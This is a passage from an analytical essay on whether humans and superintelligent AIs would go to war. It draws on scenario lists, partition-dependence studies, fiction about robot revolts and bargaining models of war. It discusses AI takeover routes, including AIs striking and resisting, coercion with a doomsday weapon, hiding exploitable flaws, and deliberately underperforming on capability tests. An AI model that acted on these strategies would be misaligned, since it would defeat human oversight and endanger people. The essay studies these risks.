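| Zookeeper | Yes | AIs | Any | Yes |
| 1984 | Yes | Humans | Force | Yes, if the ban on research followed a war |
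| Reversion | Yes | Humans | Any | Yes, if people gave up technology after a war |
| Self-destruction | No | Neither | Force or accident | No, because humans destroy themselves |

None of the twelve scenarios requires a war between humans and machines, but eight are compatible with one. In some of these eight, a war is a stretch. For example, the egalitarian utopia could have followed its citizens' defeat of a robot army, though nothing in the scenario suggests this. The fact that no scenario requires a war is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that violent conflict is likely, as is the absence of war from the list.

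Tegmark has scenarios for five of the tree's six results, but none in which humans survive and neither humans nor AIs have lasting power. The Sienickis' irreversible collapse could look like this, with scattered people living among machines that no longer work. A long war that ruined both sides could also end this way, so war would be quite a natural explanation for the one result Tegmark leaves out.

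The groups change if the sorting starts with a different question. Innovation Vista, a website that summarizes Tegmark's book, sorts the same twelve scenarios into five where superintelligence and humans coexist, four where something prevents superintelligence, and three where humans die out. The gatekeeper is grouped there with 1984 because both block further superintelligence, while in the tree the gatekeeper is with the libertarian utopia because humans and AIs both keep some power.

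### Cases that are hard to place

A war between states fought with machines can kill nearly everyone without being a war between humans and machines. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, robots make each country self-sufficient, so trade falls and governments have less to lose from fighting. Armies give AI control of tens of millions of drones because it coordinates them faster than people can. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations program red lines into their fleets. When a drone crosses one, the other side's fleet strikes back automatically and crosses another. Leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak at home, and the machines keep fighting as the population dies.

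The route is force, but every drone is carrying out a policy that some government chose, so the parties to the war are human. That would change if the drones began to resist their own commanders, or if a mistake turned the robots against all humans, as in Bussmann's "Terminator AI", since no human side would then want what the robots were doing. Turchin and Denkenberger class a wrong command to a robotic army as human error, which is compatible with this classification because they sort disasters by who caused them, while the tree sorts them by who fought whom.

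The second hard case is a war between AIs that kills people who take no part in it. Turchin and Denkenberger think such wars have received too little attention because most researchers expect one AI to get far ahead of the others. They suppose instead that about 100 teams are working towards AGI and will succeed at even intervals over two years, or about one a week. A week may be too little time for the leader to make its advantage permanent. The number of teams and their spacing are rough guesses, but if they are about right, several AIs would become powerful at about the same time, and they would either share the world or fight until only one or a few remained.

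Humans could die in a war between AIs, as people in neutral countries might die of a nuclear winter. An AI indifferent to humans could also hold them hostage, threatening to release a deadly virus unless a rival that cares about them gives in. Even two AIs that want to make people happy might fight over what happiness is, as Christian states once fought each other over religion.

A conflict in which humans are only victims or hostages isn't a war between humans and AIs. It is harder to classify when humans take sides. In the AI-intent story of *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, two AGIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of humanity, but less than half, accepts them as a government, and a global war breaks out between these people and those who refuse. Most of the soldiers on both sides may be human,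 but one side is fighting to put the AIs in power and has their help. If the AIs' own machines do a substantial part of the fighting, the war meets the definition of violent conflict between humans and AIs. If the AIs only give advice, it is closer to a civil war.

The third case involves no fighting. Suppose humans sign a treaty that leaves them a few islands and enough food, while AIs get the rest of the planet and all of space. Humans survive and AIs hold lasting power. The route is agreement if humans signed freely, but force if the AIs obtained the signatures with a threat. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that builds a doomsday weapon and demands world domination in return for not using it. They think that even a benevolent AI might do this if it expected its victory to do enough good.

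A threat isn't always easy to tell from a bad bargain, since in either case weak parties accept poor terms because they know what would happen if they refused. One possible test is whether the AIs created the danger in order to get the deal. A robber creates the danger that makes people hand over their wallets, but a buyer who pays little for a house nobody else wants didn't create the seller's weak position. It also matters whether people could change the treaty later, because they are permanently disempowered, by the Sienickis' definition, only if they have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence.

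Neither version of the treaty involves war, so both count against the claim that violent conflict is likely. But humans lose nearly everything in both, so the absence of war doesn't make the outcome good.

### Why the number of boxes says nothing about probability

Six of the tree's 24 boxes, or a quarter, involve force, but that share depends on how the questions divide the outcomes. If we split force into violence, threats and deception, the tree has six routes and 36 boxes, and 18 of them, or half, involve force. Force is still exactly as likely as before.

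Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), found in five studies that people's probability estimates lean towards equal shares for whatever events are listed, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. They suspect that people start by giving each event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts, who are experts in probability, showed it.

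Wording alone can change how people divide up the possible outcomes, and so how likely they judge each one to be. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich compared two questions about next week's weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and so a starting probability of 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and a starting probability of 1/7. People gave higher probabilities after the first wording, although both questions describe the same event.

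The original experiments were small, with between 20 and 74 people in each of the groups that a later team tried to reproduce. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. These are the average probabilities that people gave under each wording:

| Event | Starting points the wordings suggest | Average with the two-way wording | Average with the many-way wording |
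|---|---|---|---|
| One day is the week's hottest | 1/2 or 1/7 | 32% | 27% |
| A stock rises more than the 29 others in its index | 1/2 or 1/30 | 20% | 18% |
| The hottest day is one of five named days | 1/2 or 5/7 | 57% | 67% |
| A candidate gets a job | 1/2 or 1/10 | 60% | 48% |

The results mostly agree with the original ones, but the effects are weaker, and the difference for the stock is small enough to be chance. In the question about five days, the many-way wording suggests the higher starting point, and people gave higher answers under it. This makes it unlikely that such wordings simply lower every estimate. The bias was less evident when people chose between a safer payment and a riskier one. 21% took the risk under one wording and 24% under the other, which is not a reliable difference. The 2003 experiment had found 23% and 11%.

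*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a simple model in which a stated probability is a weighted mix of a person's evidence and a prior belief about all the events on the list. Suppose someone's evidence alone would put the chance of an outcome through force at 10%, the prior gives each listed route an equal share, and evidence and prior have equal weight. If force is one of four routes, its prior is 25% and the estimate is (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5%. If force is split into three routes, making six in total, its prior is 50% and the estimate is 30%. The estimate rises by more than two-thirds even though the person has learned nothing new about AI. The weights are invented, and real ones would differ between people.

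Asking for a range instead of one number doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and the ranges also shifted with the partition.

None of these studies has tested partition dependence on the question of war between humans and AIs. The effect may be strong there, because knowledge reduces the bias and nobody has experience of a superintelligence. The conflict claim may be especially easy to distort, since it says that war is more likely than not. The obvious poll question is whether such a war will happen, yes or no, and it draws uncertain people towards 50%, the threshold the claim has to pass. A list of twelve outcomes with a single entry for war would draw the same people towards 8%. A pollster could put each version to a different group, and the gap between their answers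 would show how much the wording affected the estimate.

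## Why fiction favours violent conflict

People who answer a poll question about war between humans and machines have probably watched such a war in a film such as *The Terminator* (1984). If films make this outcome easier to imagine than others, they may lead people to think it more likely, just as the wording of a question can. How far films mislead people depends on how common such wars are in fiction and on why writers choose them.

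### How often machines revolt in fiction

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| **Immortality:** people live much longer | **Inhumanity:** people lose their identity |
| **Ease:** nobody has to work | **Obsolescence:** nobody needs human workers |
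| **Gratification:** AI fulfils people's desires | **Alienation:** people no longer need each other |
| **Dominance:** AI gives its owners power over others | **Uprising:** AI turns against us |

Which side of each pair comes true depends on whether people keep control of the machines. In the last pair, people build a machine to gain power over others, lose control of it, and become its victims. Uprising is one of eight themes, but a list of themes can't show how often each occurs.

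The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) also puts control at the centre. It summarizes four workshops at which more than 150 academics, journalists, politicians and others discussed how the English-speaking West portrays AI, and it does not claim to be a systematic review. In one speaker's analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif of films about AI. But people can lose control without a war, as in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", where humanity depends on a machine for everything and worships it, until it breaks down.

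The largest count is Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a newsletter article by a data analyst. The analyst trained a model to classify more than 24,000 films from their Wikipedia summaries, by whether each had an AI character and whether that character was humanity's friend or enemy. By this count, AI appears in almost 15% of this decade's mainstream films and is a villain in about half of those, a proportion that has held steady for seventy years. The analyst doesn't report the model's accuracy. Many of the villains also do much less than wage war. One of the most famous, the ship's computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills a handful of astronauts.

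*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) classified by hand 108 different robots from 134 popular films. Of the 59 that work as servants or assistants, 49 stay loyal to their owners and ten (17%) do not. We can't infer much from this about robots built as soldiers. The 108 robots also include six successive models from the *Terminator* films, and nearly all the films are American or Western European.

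Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, let software do the sorting. They collected plot synopses of 113 films about AI and robots, 565 pages in all. The program split the text into short passages and grouped those that used similar words. It could classify 73% of the passages, which fell into six groups:

| Group | Share of classified text | Typical films | Typical content |
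|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27% | *Terminator* series, *RoboCop*, *9* | Machines and humans chase and shoot each other |
| Support | 22% | *Star Wars* series | AIs help humans in battle |
| Relationship | 17% | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan* | People create AIs and live with the results |
| Production | 14% | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* | People try to save society from collapse |
| Rule | 12% | *Matrix* series, *Eagle Eye* | A system dictates what people do |
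| Institution | 8% | *Colossus*, *WarGames* | Governments rely on computers for defence |

These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. The program looks only at vocabulary, so it can't identify who is shooting whom. The two groups full of combat make up almost half of the classified text, but in nearly half of that text the machines are on the humans' side. On the other hand, *The Matrix* (1999) is in the "rule" group even though its human characters have already lost a war against machines.

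*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list the moments in 824 works, including 95 scientific books, when an AI or a robot made an important decision. People then judged possible decisions for a small set of 51 questions, and the fictional machines' choices agreed with their judgement only 21.2% of the time. This much darker result doesn't contradict the finding that most robot servants are loyal, because a plot often turns on the one moment when a machine does something terrible. The model's descriptions also came from its training rather than from the works themselves, and some were wrong. Its description of *The Terminator* had the military computer Skynet attacking humanity to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet saw humans as a threat to itself.

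Hostile machines are common in fiction but not the rule. They are villains in about half of the films with AI, take up about a quarter of the text in the synopses, and make up about a sixth of the servants. These figures don't measure how common wars are. Wars are probably rarer than villains, although a film in which the audience sides with the rebels could be a war story without a villainous AI. Machine wars still seem to be far more common in films than in lists of possible futures, such as Tegmark's twelve scenarios or Bussmann's 73.

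### Why writers choose war

Stories need conflict, which favours gloomy futures in general. The Royal Society's participants noted that a perfect world makes a dull story because nothing goes wrong in it. A war story also needs an enemy strong enough to frighten the audience and weak enough to lose. Skynet starts a nuclear war that kills most of humanity, but a few decades later human guerrillas are beating it, so it sends a killer robot back in time to prevent their leader's birth. A quick victory for the machines would leave the heroes with nothing to do, so writers assume that humans and machines have comparable power for years. That assumption is one of the most doubtful parts of the conflict claim. Gizmodo's *7 Totally Unexpected Outcomes That Could Follow the Singularity* includes a human victory over a superintelligence because it is so improbable.

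The need for drama explains why there is fighting, but not why machines are the enemy. The *Star Wars* films are as violent as the *Terminator* films, but the robots in *Star Wars* mostly help the heroes. The Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels is a rich and peaceful civilization governed by benevolent AIs called Minds, and its human citizens have little to complain about. Banks thought people and AIs could live happily together, and he took most of his plots from the Culture's dealings with other civilizations. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the Culture's humans and machines fight together against an alien empire.

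Human motives make a machine easy to understand, because audiences need no explanation for revenge, ambition or fear of death. Simon observes that most doomsday fiction gives AIs traits such as anger and possessiveness, which humans evolved to help them survive and which it would be foolish to program into a machine. In the films that Saffari and colleagues studied, robots that become self-aware start to fear for their survival or want to evolve, and some then attack humans. The wish to survive is plausible, since a machine can't pursue its goals once it is switched off. HAL kills because its makers gave it badly chosen goals, which is closer to what AI researchers worry about than hatred of people.

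Another explanation is that the robots stand for people. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave us the word "robot", from *robota*. CTech's *Robots in movies* translates this as "work" and notes that Čapek thought of his robots as forced labourers. In the play, a factory grows robots from artificial living matter and sells them as cheap workers. Governments buy them as soldiers, and the robots eventually kill every human except one builder, who works with his hands as they do. The story is easy to read as a revolt of workers or slaves against their masters. Saffari and colleagues find the same use of robots in recent films and series, where people's cruelty to them is a metaphor for racism, xenophobia and class divisions, and some of the robots respond with conspiracy, rebellion or open war.

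The Royal Society's report also offers an explanation from colonial history. Europeans justified their rule over other peoples by claiming to be more intelligent, so their descendants may expect a more intelligent machine to treat them as their ancestors treated those peoples.

Older stories give this explanation some support. The intelligent golden maidens in Homer's *Iliad* serve the god who made them and never rebel. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos, a bronze giant from a later Greek epic, which kills on behalf of its owners by throwing boulders at invaders of Crete. According to the Royal Society, Japanese fiction more often portrays AI as a friend or a tool than as a servant or slave, as in the *Astro Boy* comics of the 1950s and 1960s. If the fear of revolt comes from a history of slavery and colonial rule, we would expect such differences between cultures.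 But these are impressions from well-known works, and a proper test would require counting revolts in Japanese and Western stories.

If the robots in Čapek's R.U.R. represent slaves, their revolt reflects his views on slavery. A revolt could still be a reasonable guess about AI if future AIs have interests of their own and people ignore them, but that guess would have to be based on facts about the AIs, which Čapek didn't have.

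Films also favour things that a camera can show. Saffari and colleagues classed 74 of their 108 robots as humanoid. An actor can play a humanoid robot in a gunfight, but a program that manipulates markets is much harder to film. The villain of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* is an AI without a body, and Stat Significant's analyst complains that the film's first hour consists mostly of people explaining the AI's plan to each other. This preference for the visible would lead films to overstate how often a conflict with AI takes the form of a battle, even if they were right about how often conflict occurs.

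Stories that make money then get imitated. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, has complained that studios approve films because they resemble earlier ones. *The Terminator* had five sequels by 2019, and British newspapers often illustrate articles about AI safety with its robots. Stories that didn't sell are mostly forgotten. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 fictional AIs, chosen with the help of Japanese critics and writers for variety instead of fame. Many were vehicles, equipment or infrastructure, which few people think of when they hear "AI in science fiction".

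### What happens when others retell a story

All of these pressures are visible in the later history of two books whose authors were less interested in robot wars than their successors.

Isaac Asimov called the fear that our creations will turn on us the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, and he was tired of stories that relied on it. His robots obey three laws: they may not harm humans or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless doing so would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless doing so would break either of the first two. People have since proposed the laws as real rules for robots. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls them a storytelling device. Osawa and colleagues agree, and add that most of the stories in *I, Robot* (1950) depend on behaviour that no one could have predicted from the laws alone.

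The last story in that book, "The Evitable Conflict", describes something close to what we have called disempowerment. Machines manage the world economy so well that nobody can do without them, and they quietly arrange small misfortunes for people who oppose them. When a politician protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, a psychologist who studies robots replies that it never had one. The story contains no fighting. The 2004 film *I, Robot* borrowed Asimov's title, his laws and the idea of an AI that takes power for humanity's own good, but the film's AI does so with an army of robots in the streets.

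Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after the Butlerian Jihad, in which humans destroyed all thinking machines and made it a commandment never to build another. A feudal society followed, with specially trained people in place of computers. Gizmodo presents the Jihad as a victory over superintelligence. The novel says little about the fighting and is more ambiguous. One character explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines, which allowed other people who owned machines to enslave them. This makes the Jihad sound at least partly like a revolution against human masters. In 2002, Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson began a trilogy that portrays the Jihad as a long war against robot armies.

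In both cases, a story about humans who gradually gave up control became a story about a battle. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they help distinguish between the explanations. Nobody learned anything between 1950 and 2004 that made a robot army a more likely way for Asimov's Machines to take over, but a big-budget film needed action.

### What a story can be evidence for

Bostrom called this problem the *good-story bias* in *Existential Risks* (2002). Much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction, so the futures that make good stories feel familiar, and familiar things seem likely. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning and nothing takes its place. He thought this might well be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but nobody would enjoy watching it.

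Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, went further in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He argued that correcting for particular distortions, such as happy endings, isn't enough because a story contains no probabilities. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a machine will be hostile can consider both possibilities, but a novelist has to choose one, and then choose again for every other detail. Readers may later treat the story almost like a historical case, as if Skynet had happened once and might happen again. Yudkowsky objected even to starting a discussion with *The Terminator* in order to disagree with it, because people then begin from the film and adjust too little, the same mistake that may cause partition dependence.

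Stat Significant found that AI is a villain in about half of the films that feature it, and wrote, not entirely seriously, that according to mainstream entertainment there is a roughly 50% chance that AI will try to annihilate us. But the count only measures what screenwriters chose. The proportion also stayed at about half while computers developed from room-sized machines into chatbots. If writers had been responding to evidence about AI, we would expect it to have changed at some point.

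Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument exact. What matters is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of a war between humans and AIs. You then learn that films about such wars are popular. These films attract audiences for reasons that have nothing to do with the future, so say the chance of their being popular is 95% whether or not a war is coming. The updated probability is

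(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.20,

so you have learned nothing. Even if screenwriters had some real insight, and popular war films were only 76% likely in a world where no war was coming, the probability would rise to just 24%.

The same calculation shows that sounding like science fiction is no reason to dismiss a danger. If war films are equally likely in both worlds, their popularity can't lower the probability of war either. A person who estimates 20% because of an argument about what AIs would want has no reason to reduce that number on learning that James Cameron made a film with a similar plot. Only someone whose estimate came from intuitions they got from films needs to correct it, and they should go back to what they would have thought without the films, which isn't zero. Bostrom's point is also only partly reassuring, because if good stories make war seem too likely,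 they also make it easy to neglect disasters that would be boring to watch, including extinction without a fight.

Stories can still contain arguments, which we can assess like any others. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that fiction lets the public examine whether a feared future is plausible. Some fears turn out to be unfounded once a writer spells them out, and readers begin to consider others that had sounded too strange to take seriously. Vinge wrote novels as well as his paper on the singularity, and his argument that competition would drive countries to build superhuman machines is no stronger or weaker in one form than in the other.

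A good record of predictions would be a better reason to trust science fiction than its popularity. Osawa and colleagues mention that Japanese readers credit Sakyo Komatsu's novel *Virus* with predicting the Covid-19 pandemic, and that Shinichi Hoshi imagined something like an online AI service on the telephone network. These are impressive, but writers have published so many futures that some were bound to come close. To know whether science fiction writers predict well, we would also have to count their failed predictions, most of which nobody remembers.

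### Whether films change what people expect

People often connect AI with films. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of how researchers in human-computer interaction use science fiction, quotes a study that asked people what the term "AI" brought to mind. Most described films, including *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001*. A plausible reason, given in the Royal Society's report, is that most people know little about the technology itself and have to rely on stories and the products they use. However, people can think of a film when they hear about AI without believing its plot.

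In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen, and measured their attitudes to robots with a standard questionnaire. Half the films portrayed robots positively and half negatively. People who had seen more of the films felt more positive about robots, especially those who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E*. Robot films therefore don't seem to simply frighten their audiences.

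The study can't show that the films caused the difference. People who already like robots probably go to more films about them, and the researchers recruited part of their sample at a cinema event in London. The questionnaire also measured feelings about robots, not expectations of war, and someone may enjoy a robot's company but still expect a superintelligence to be dangerous. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* or a film without AI, then asking them some weeks later how likely they thought a war, a quiet takeover and peaceful coexistence were. A lasting gap between the groups would be direct evidence of good-story bias.

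If films do shape expectations, they may also affect what people plan for, and perhaps the behaviour of AI models that learn from such stories. People who worked on nuclear power told the Royal Society's workshops that public fear had partly helped their industry, because it forced engineers to take safety seriously from the start. Fear of a robot war could have a similar effect on AI, but it could also lead governments to prepare for the wrong thing. For example, a treaty against armed robots would do little about an AI like the one in "The Evitable Conflict", which achieves its aims without weapons.

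## Bargaining theory and the causes of war

Opponents negotiate all the time, and most of their disputes never become wars. The bargaining model of war can help test the third part of the conflict claim, that humans and AIs would fight instead of settling.

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the model to humans and AIs and concludes that there is a significant chance of war. He assumes that the AIs have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. These assumptions cover the first two parts of the conflict claim, so his argument is about how likely war would be if both were true. He leaves out much stronger AIs, since they would have no need to bargain with us. He gives no probability, and a "significant chance" could be well below one half.

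The AIs would not need a state of their own to fight a war. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pooling money and protecting one another until they can resist a small country. They might also fight as rebels inside a human state, since most modern wars are civil wars.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two sides fight when war destroys things they both want. Both would do better to agree in advance on roughly the result they expect and avoid the losses of fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing, not just that each side hopes to gain something by fighting.

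In the model, sides A and B divide a resource worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the resource and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability p. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A accepts any peaceful share of at least p(1 − d), and B accepts any division that leaves A with no more than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, both sides prefer peace as long as A gets between 0.4 and 0.6, an interval called the *bargaining range*.

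The width of the range always equals d, the share that war would destroy, because peace leaves that share for the two sides to divide. Unequal strength shifts the range but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning is 0.9 and d is 0.2, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92.

The result holds only if the sides can divide the resource and are reluctant to gamble. Fearon thinks that few disputes are indivisible, since one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions on other issues. Electricity and computing power are easy to divide. But an AI might like to gamble. Suppose its only project needs 70% of the resource and any smaller share is useless to it. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, its opponent will concede no more than 60%, while a war gives the AI an even chance of getting 80%. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a better deal exists even in cases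 like this. The two sides could toss a coin for the whole resource, which gives each the same odds as the war and destroys nothing. This works only if the loser accepts the result.

### When the sides disagree about who would win

The first of Goldstein's three causes is an *information failure*, in which the two sides disagree about each side's chance of winning. Each side judges an offer by its own estimate of how a war would end. No deal can satisfy both if the sum of their estimates of their own chances, multiplied by (1 − d), is more than 1. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resource (d = 0.2). If the AIs think they have a 90% chance of winning and humans think they have a 50% chance, the result is (0.9 + 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.12, and no deal is possible. If the AIs' estimate is 70%, the result is 0.96, and a narrow range of possible deals remains.

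Goldstein gives many reasons why estimates of each side's chance of winning a war between humans and AIs could be wrong. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning. There has never been such a war to learn from, and it might be fought over control of networks instead of land. Biological weapons would do nothing to a computer. AIs also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and even their makers can't fully explain how they reach decisions.

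But uncertainty alone doesn't cause war. If both sides are cautious and each gives itself a 40% chance, the sum is (0.4 + 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.64, and they have more room for a deal than if both knew the true odds. War requires both sides to be too optimistic, or one to be far too optimistic. Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident because many of them doubt that AIs could ever be real opponents. He also thinks that AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data, and that either might bluff. His claim that war could break out even between rational sides is hard to reconcile with human overconfidence, which is a mistake. Fearon argues that fully rational parties disagree only if one of them knows something the other doesn't.

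A side with such knowledge often has good reason to keep it secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them. Russia refused to make real concessions because it did not think Japan would dare to attack. Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim that Japan was stronger than it looked, and explaining the plan would have ruined it. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would face the same problem, because engineers would repair the flaw if the AI proved it existed.

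*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal models, shows that no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace when military strength is secret. A strong side will settle only for a large share. If claiming to be strong were enough to get one, weak sides would claim it too, so the procedure has to attach some risk of war to the claim. But if strength is public and the only secret is how much each side would suffer from fighting, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to strength, and both sides will accept.

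This is an argument for testing AIs' abilities, because good tests make hidden strength public. The tests would have to measure abilities that matter in a war, and an AI might deliberately do badly on them. They would also inform only humans, so the AIs might still underestimate weapons that human armies keep secret.

Information failure is a weaker cause of the kind of war in the conflict claim for two other reasons. First, disagreement matters less the more destructive a war would be. If war would destroy half of everything, even two sides that are both certain of victory can find a deal, because each expects to win only the surviving half, and an even split now would give it just as much. This reasoning is weaker if AIs don't care about what a war would destroy, such as farmland and cities. Second, fighting reveals who is stronger. Powell points out that secret information explains long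 wars poorly, because after a few years each side knows what the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, so something else must have kept most of them going.

### When one side is growing stronger

Powell proposes that a *commitment problem* can cause war. The sides agree about the odds of winning, and a deal exists that both prefer to war, but at least one side can't be trusted to keep it. Goldstein's second cause, a shift in power, creates such a problem.

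Suppose humans and AIs have a resource worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 in ten years. A war today would give the winner both resources but destroy a tenth of each. Humans would win with probability 0.8, so war is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If humans choose peace, the AIs can give them at most all of today's resource. By the second division, humans' chance of winning a war has fallen to p′. If the AIs make the final offer, they will offer only what humans could expect from a war at that point, which is 0.9p′. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9p′ to humans. If p′ is below about 0.49, this is less than 1.44, and humans attack even if the AIs offer them all of today's resource.

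The AIs would promise humans a better share in ten years to avoid this war. But humans know that once the AIs are strong, nothing will make them keep the promise. Fearon emphasizes that the declining side fights now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. This can happen without either side being hostile or mistaken about the other.

The threshold depends on the rules of the negotiation. If humans made the final offer, they could keep the tenth that a war would destroy, and they would attack only if p′ were below about 0.38. A longer future makes war more likely, because what the AIs can hand over today becomes small compared with what is still to come. Powell showed that when both sides are patient and their dispute never ends, the declining side attacks if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d, even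 if it makes all the offers. With d = 0.1, any sudden fall of more than about 11 percentage points is enough, such as from 80% to 68%.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift: AIs improve steadily as companies train them with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and an intelligence explosion could speed this up. How far this would change the odds in a war is less clear, because a model might double its score on a reasoning test overnight and still have no factories, robots or power stations of its own. However, its skill at breaking into computers could matter at once.

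Another problem with this example is that it treats humans as a single decision-maker. Humanity as a whole may be losing power to AIs, but the governments and companies with the most advanced AIs are gaining power over their human rivals. They are also best able to stop the AIs by force, and have the least reason to do it. If they wait until it is too late, humanity is disempowered without a war. If they act before the AIs can resist, they may only need to switch off some data centres, which isn't a war either. A preventive war requires people to act together after the AIs can fight but before they are too strong to beat.

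An advantage from striking first can make even a stable balance dangerous. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but can't safely turn their backs on each other. If two sides are equal, war destroys a tenth of the resource, and whoever attacks first wins 56% of the time, then attacking is worth 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the resource to either side. Each side then needs more than half of the resource to stay peaceful, which is impossible. A surprise cyberattack could easily give an advantage of this size. But Fearon doubts that such calculations start many wars on their own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, they did not conclude that war was certain whatever diplomats agreed.

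### Whether small concessions can keep the peace

Some deals change the balance of power. A country that gives up a strategic hill, for example, will be weaker in the next dispute. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would face two disputes of this kind, over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AIs.

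However, a later result of Fearon's, which Powell explains, as do Baliga and Sjöström, suggests a compromise is possible if the concessions are small enough. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the world's computing power. It has a 20% share and would rather fight than keep only that share. Humans give it slightly more each year. The AI accepts, because the extra computing power and the stronger position it will have next year are together worth as much as a war now. Humans prefer this to war because they keep what the war would have destroyed. If both sides are patient, the concessions shrink towards nothing as the AI's share approaches 83%, the point where its share equals its chance of winning.

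War becomes a risk again if power shifts in large jumps, because a single concession then gives away too much power. Powell calculates that when war destroys a share d of the resource, a jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain, or 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth. Self-improvement seems divisible enough to avoid such jumps, since humans could approve one modest upgrade at a time and test the result. An off-switch is harder to divide, though it could cover only some data centres.

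This is a serious objection to Goldstein's claim about self-improvement, but not to his broader argument about power shifts. In Fearon's result, the AI gains power only through concessions, so humans control how fast its power grows. If AIs improve secretly, or because companies keep building better ones, nobody is choosing how fast their power grows. Slow growth is still safer than fast growth, because the AIs have more time to compensate humans before the balance has changed completely. The peace in the example is also a poor outcome for humans, whose share of the computing power falls from 80% to 17%.

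### When a war has no natural limits

Goldstein's third cause is about how wars escalate. Human armies often hold back even while they are fighting, by sparing cities or not using poison gas. He describes this choice with a game whose payoffs show how much each side values the result:

| | AIs fight a limited war | AIs fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a limited war** | Humans 0.4, AIs 0.4 | Humans 0, AIs 0.3 |
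| **Humans fight a total war** | Humans 0.3, AIs 0 | Humans 0.1, AIs 0.1 |

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by breaking a limit that the other respects, since it would get 0.3 instead of 0.4. But if one side expects total war, it does better to fight one too, getting 0.1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and total war are both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

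The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies settle such expectations with *focal points*, which are solutions that stand out to everybody. If several people will win a prize for all picking the same positive whole number without communicating, they tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons can be a focal point. "No gas" is a simpler rule than "only a little gas", and each side can tell at once when the other has broken it.

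Such limits work best if both sides have something similar to lose. A government that bombs an enemy's cities can expect the enemy to bomb its own. An AI may have no cities or children, and it may have no civilians either, since any copy might join the fighting. Humans would then have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own civilians. Data centres may also be in the middle of human cities, so humans could not attack the AIs without killing their own people.

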